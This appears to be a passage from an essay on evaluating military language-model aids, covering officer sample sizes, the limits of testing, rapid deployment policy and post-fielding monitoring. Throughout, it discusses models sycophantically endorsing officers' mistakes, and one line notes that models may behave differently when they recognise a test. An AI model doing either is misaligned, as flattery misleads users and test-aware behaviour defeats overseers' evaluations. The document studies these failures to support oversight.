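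Two refinements make the scores more trustworthy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only questions that a model still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the order of the options, which removes many lucky guesses. The testers should also run each prompt about 20 times with the model's normal randomness. If a model gives in on 20% of runs, its most likely reply is still not to give in, so a test that scores only that reply would detect no sycophancy. Running four prompts 20 times for each of 200 sites produces 16,000 replies. Software can score one-word verdicts, so the computing will probably cost much less than finding 200 confirmed sites.

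### How many officers a team test needs

The testers might next compare two interfaces, one that links each claim to its source passage and one that does not, to see which leads officers into fewer commission errors. The number of independent trials each group needs is:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real difference of size |*p*₁ − *p*₂|, at 80%. Distinguishing the civilians' 9.0% rate from the West Point cadets' 3.9% requires about 363 independent trials per group.

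Officers will do several trials each, and an officer who is trusting in one trial tends to be trusting in the others. With ten trials per officer and a correlation of 0.1 between one officer's trials, the number of trials required grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 690 trials, or 69 officers, for a total of 138 officers. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess until a pilot study measures it. If it were 0.3, each group would need 135 officers.

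At ten minutes a trial, 138 officers would spend 230 hours, or about 29 working days in total. Preparing the cases could easily take longer. Since the choice of questions strongly affected the results in the trials by Ping and colleagues, the testers should spread the officers over perhaps 60 cases. If an analyst needs two days to prepare each case, the full set would take 120 days of work. The testers can reuse the cases as long as nobody leaks them.

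Smaller differences are far more expensive to detect. Distinguishing 6% from 3.9% would take about 318 officers per group, on the same assumptions.

If the testers count only trials with wrong advice, the West Point estimates of 18.2% and 8.3% are the better guide, and 183 independent trials per group are enough. An aid that is wrong half the time would give each officer five such trials in ten, so 52 officers per group would be enough, but officers would soon stop trusting it. A more realistic aid that is wrong one time in ten would give each officer only one such trial in ten, so the test would need 183 officers per group. Giving each officer a full day of 40 cases would reduce the number to about 60 per group.

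### Testing for a shared mistake

To test for sycophancy, testers need officers who start out wrong, so they can brief them with a plausible but mistaken suspicion that does not appear in the files. Each officer writes down his judgement and his confidence in it before using the model. Half of the officers then question the model in their own words. For the other half, software removes their opinions from the prompts before the model receives them.

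The main score is how often officers who start with a wrong answer end with the right one, not how often they change their answers. Comparing their confidence before and after using the model also shows whether it made them surer of a mistake.

This part of the test may need fewer people. In the earlier worked example, the independent aid contradicted 24 of the officer's 30 mistakes, and the aid that echoed him half the time contradicted 12. If officers accept half of these objections, they correct 40% of their mistakes with the first aid and 20% with the second. Distinguishing those rates takes about 82 independent trials per group. If each officer is initially wrong on three of his ten cases, 33 officers per group would be enough, again assuming a correlation of 0.1. A less sycophantic model would reduce the correction rate by less, so the test would need more officers.

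Testers can't rely on a live model to endorse an officer's mistake when a test requires it, so they should add some cases with a prepared reply that does. The live cases measure how often the model endorses mistakes, and the prepared cases measure how often officers keep a mistake after a reply endorses it.

### Why the results may not carry over

Machine learning has no theory for estimating how a model will perform between tested conditions, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense office responsible for developmental testing. Aerodynamics, by contrast, lets an engineer who has tested a wing at two speeds estimate what happens in between. Small changes in a machine learning model's input can produce chaotic changes in its output, so a model that correctly classifies compounds in one town may fail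 in the next for reasons no one could have predicted.

Random sampling avoids part of this problem. The 1% bound from 300 summaries doesn't depend on any theory of how the model works, but it applies only to the kind of work the testers sampled. It would be little help in predicting how the model would perform in the first week of a war against a different enemy. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers offers limited help with language models, because it leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to future editions.

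Testers cannot score some outputs during a test. They cannot check a forecast that the enemy will withdraw within a month until the month is over, and they need many such forecasts to judge calibration. Plans are harder to score, because nobody learns what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected. Experienced officers can grade a plan, but they may share the commander's assumptions.

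Scenarios also lack combat stress. Testers can impose a timer, wake officers at three in the morning and fill the radio with noise, but they cannot make the officers believe they are about to be attacked, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Stress could make officers accept advice faster or cling to their first idea, so testers don't know which way to adjust their results to account for it.

A one-day test measures how much officers trust the model that day. After six months without a visible error, the same officers may have stopped opening the original reports. Testers could repeat the team test with some of them after three and six months, using new cases. This would detect a decline in checking, but only after the model had entered service.

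Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use.

### When the prompt, the data or the model changes

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and data that was tested. A contractor who rewrites the hidden instructions to make replies shorter may change how often the model gives in, as the experiment with the formatting instruction suggests. A new data source can introduce records that use a different date format or contain somebody else's opinions. When discussing retraining, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend comparing the model's accuracy on the old and new sources.

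Whole models may soon be replaced faster than anyone can run a team test. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. In its strategy memo, the department lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

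In practice, deployment has been slower. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and it went live 203 days later, on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that months of security testing came first. A team test could have fitted into those months, but the wait doesn't show how quickly the department will install later versions.

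Under a 30-day schedule, the headquarters in the example could rerun its fixed questions and paired prompts overnight after every change. Checking 300 new summaries by hand would take one analyst about four weeks, so the headquarters would need several analysts or an automated grader. If a team test takes six weeks to organise and analyse, the model will be obsolete before the results arrive.

Some of those results would still apply after the model is replaced. The cases with prepared replies measure how often officers keep a mistake that the software has endorsed, which depends mostly on the officers. The headquarters could combine this rate with the new model's sycophancy rate to roughly estimate the joint error. It should repeat the team test sooner if the new model writes longer or more confident replies, because those could change how much officers trust it.

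### Restricting use, or fielding and monitoring

One conclusion from these limits is that armed forces should keep language models out of target identification and similar work until they have run team tests. The test described above would occupy 138 officers for less than two hours each, a small burden compared with the harm from a mistaken strike. But withholding models can also lead to errors, since staff officers make mistakes without them and even the echoing aid in the worked example made the officer more accurate. No team test can reproduce months of combat, so the evidence will never be complete. The restriction therefore needs a stated condition for lifting it, such as a maximum error rate in a team test of a given size.

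The other conclusion is that militaries should field models in low-stakes roles and monitor them. Real use involves pressure, long habituation and unusual prompts that tests lack. The January memo calls for similar field experiments, with feedback "within days not years", but does not limit them to low-stakes work. However, a model's success with travel forms is poor evidence of how it will perform in a command post, and officers who learn to trust it on forms may also trust it on targeting.

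The memo directs officials to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on the mission. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot than to a critical one. If usage counts for more than accuracy, the department could end up funding sycophantic systems.

For intelligence summaries, the headquarters could combine the two approaches by letting the model summarise reports that an analyst will read anyway, and requiring a team test before anyone nominates a target from a summary alone. Drinkall argues that benchmark results help operators assess a model's suggestions critically. Officers could receive the measured failure rates for the kind of question they ask, which would be more useful than a label such as "extensively tested".

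Monitoring needs the same records as an accident investigation, from the complete prompt to the advice the officer rejected. It also needs:

- a count of all uses, since ten known errors could come from a hundred summaries or a million
- a dated log of every change to the instructions, data sources and model
- the true answer, when somebody learns it, and how they learned it
- each warning that staff dismissed, with the reason

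User complaints will not reveal a mistake that the officer and the model share, because the officer will not notice it. To find such mistakes, the headquarters would have to pick summaries at random, including ones that everybody liked, and have an analyst who has not seen the officer's opinion check them against the reports. At 50 summaries a week, checking 300 would take six weeks. If a new model replaced the old one after 30 days, about 214 would have been checked, and finding no failures among them would put an upper bound of 1.4% on the old model's failure rate.
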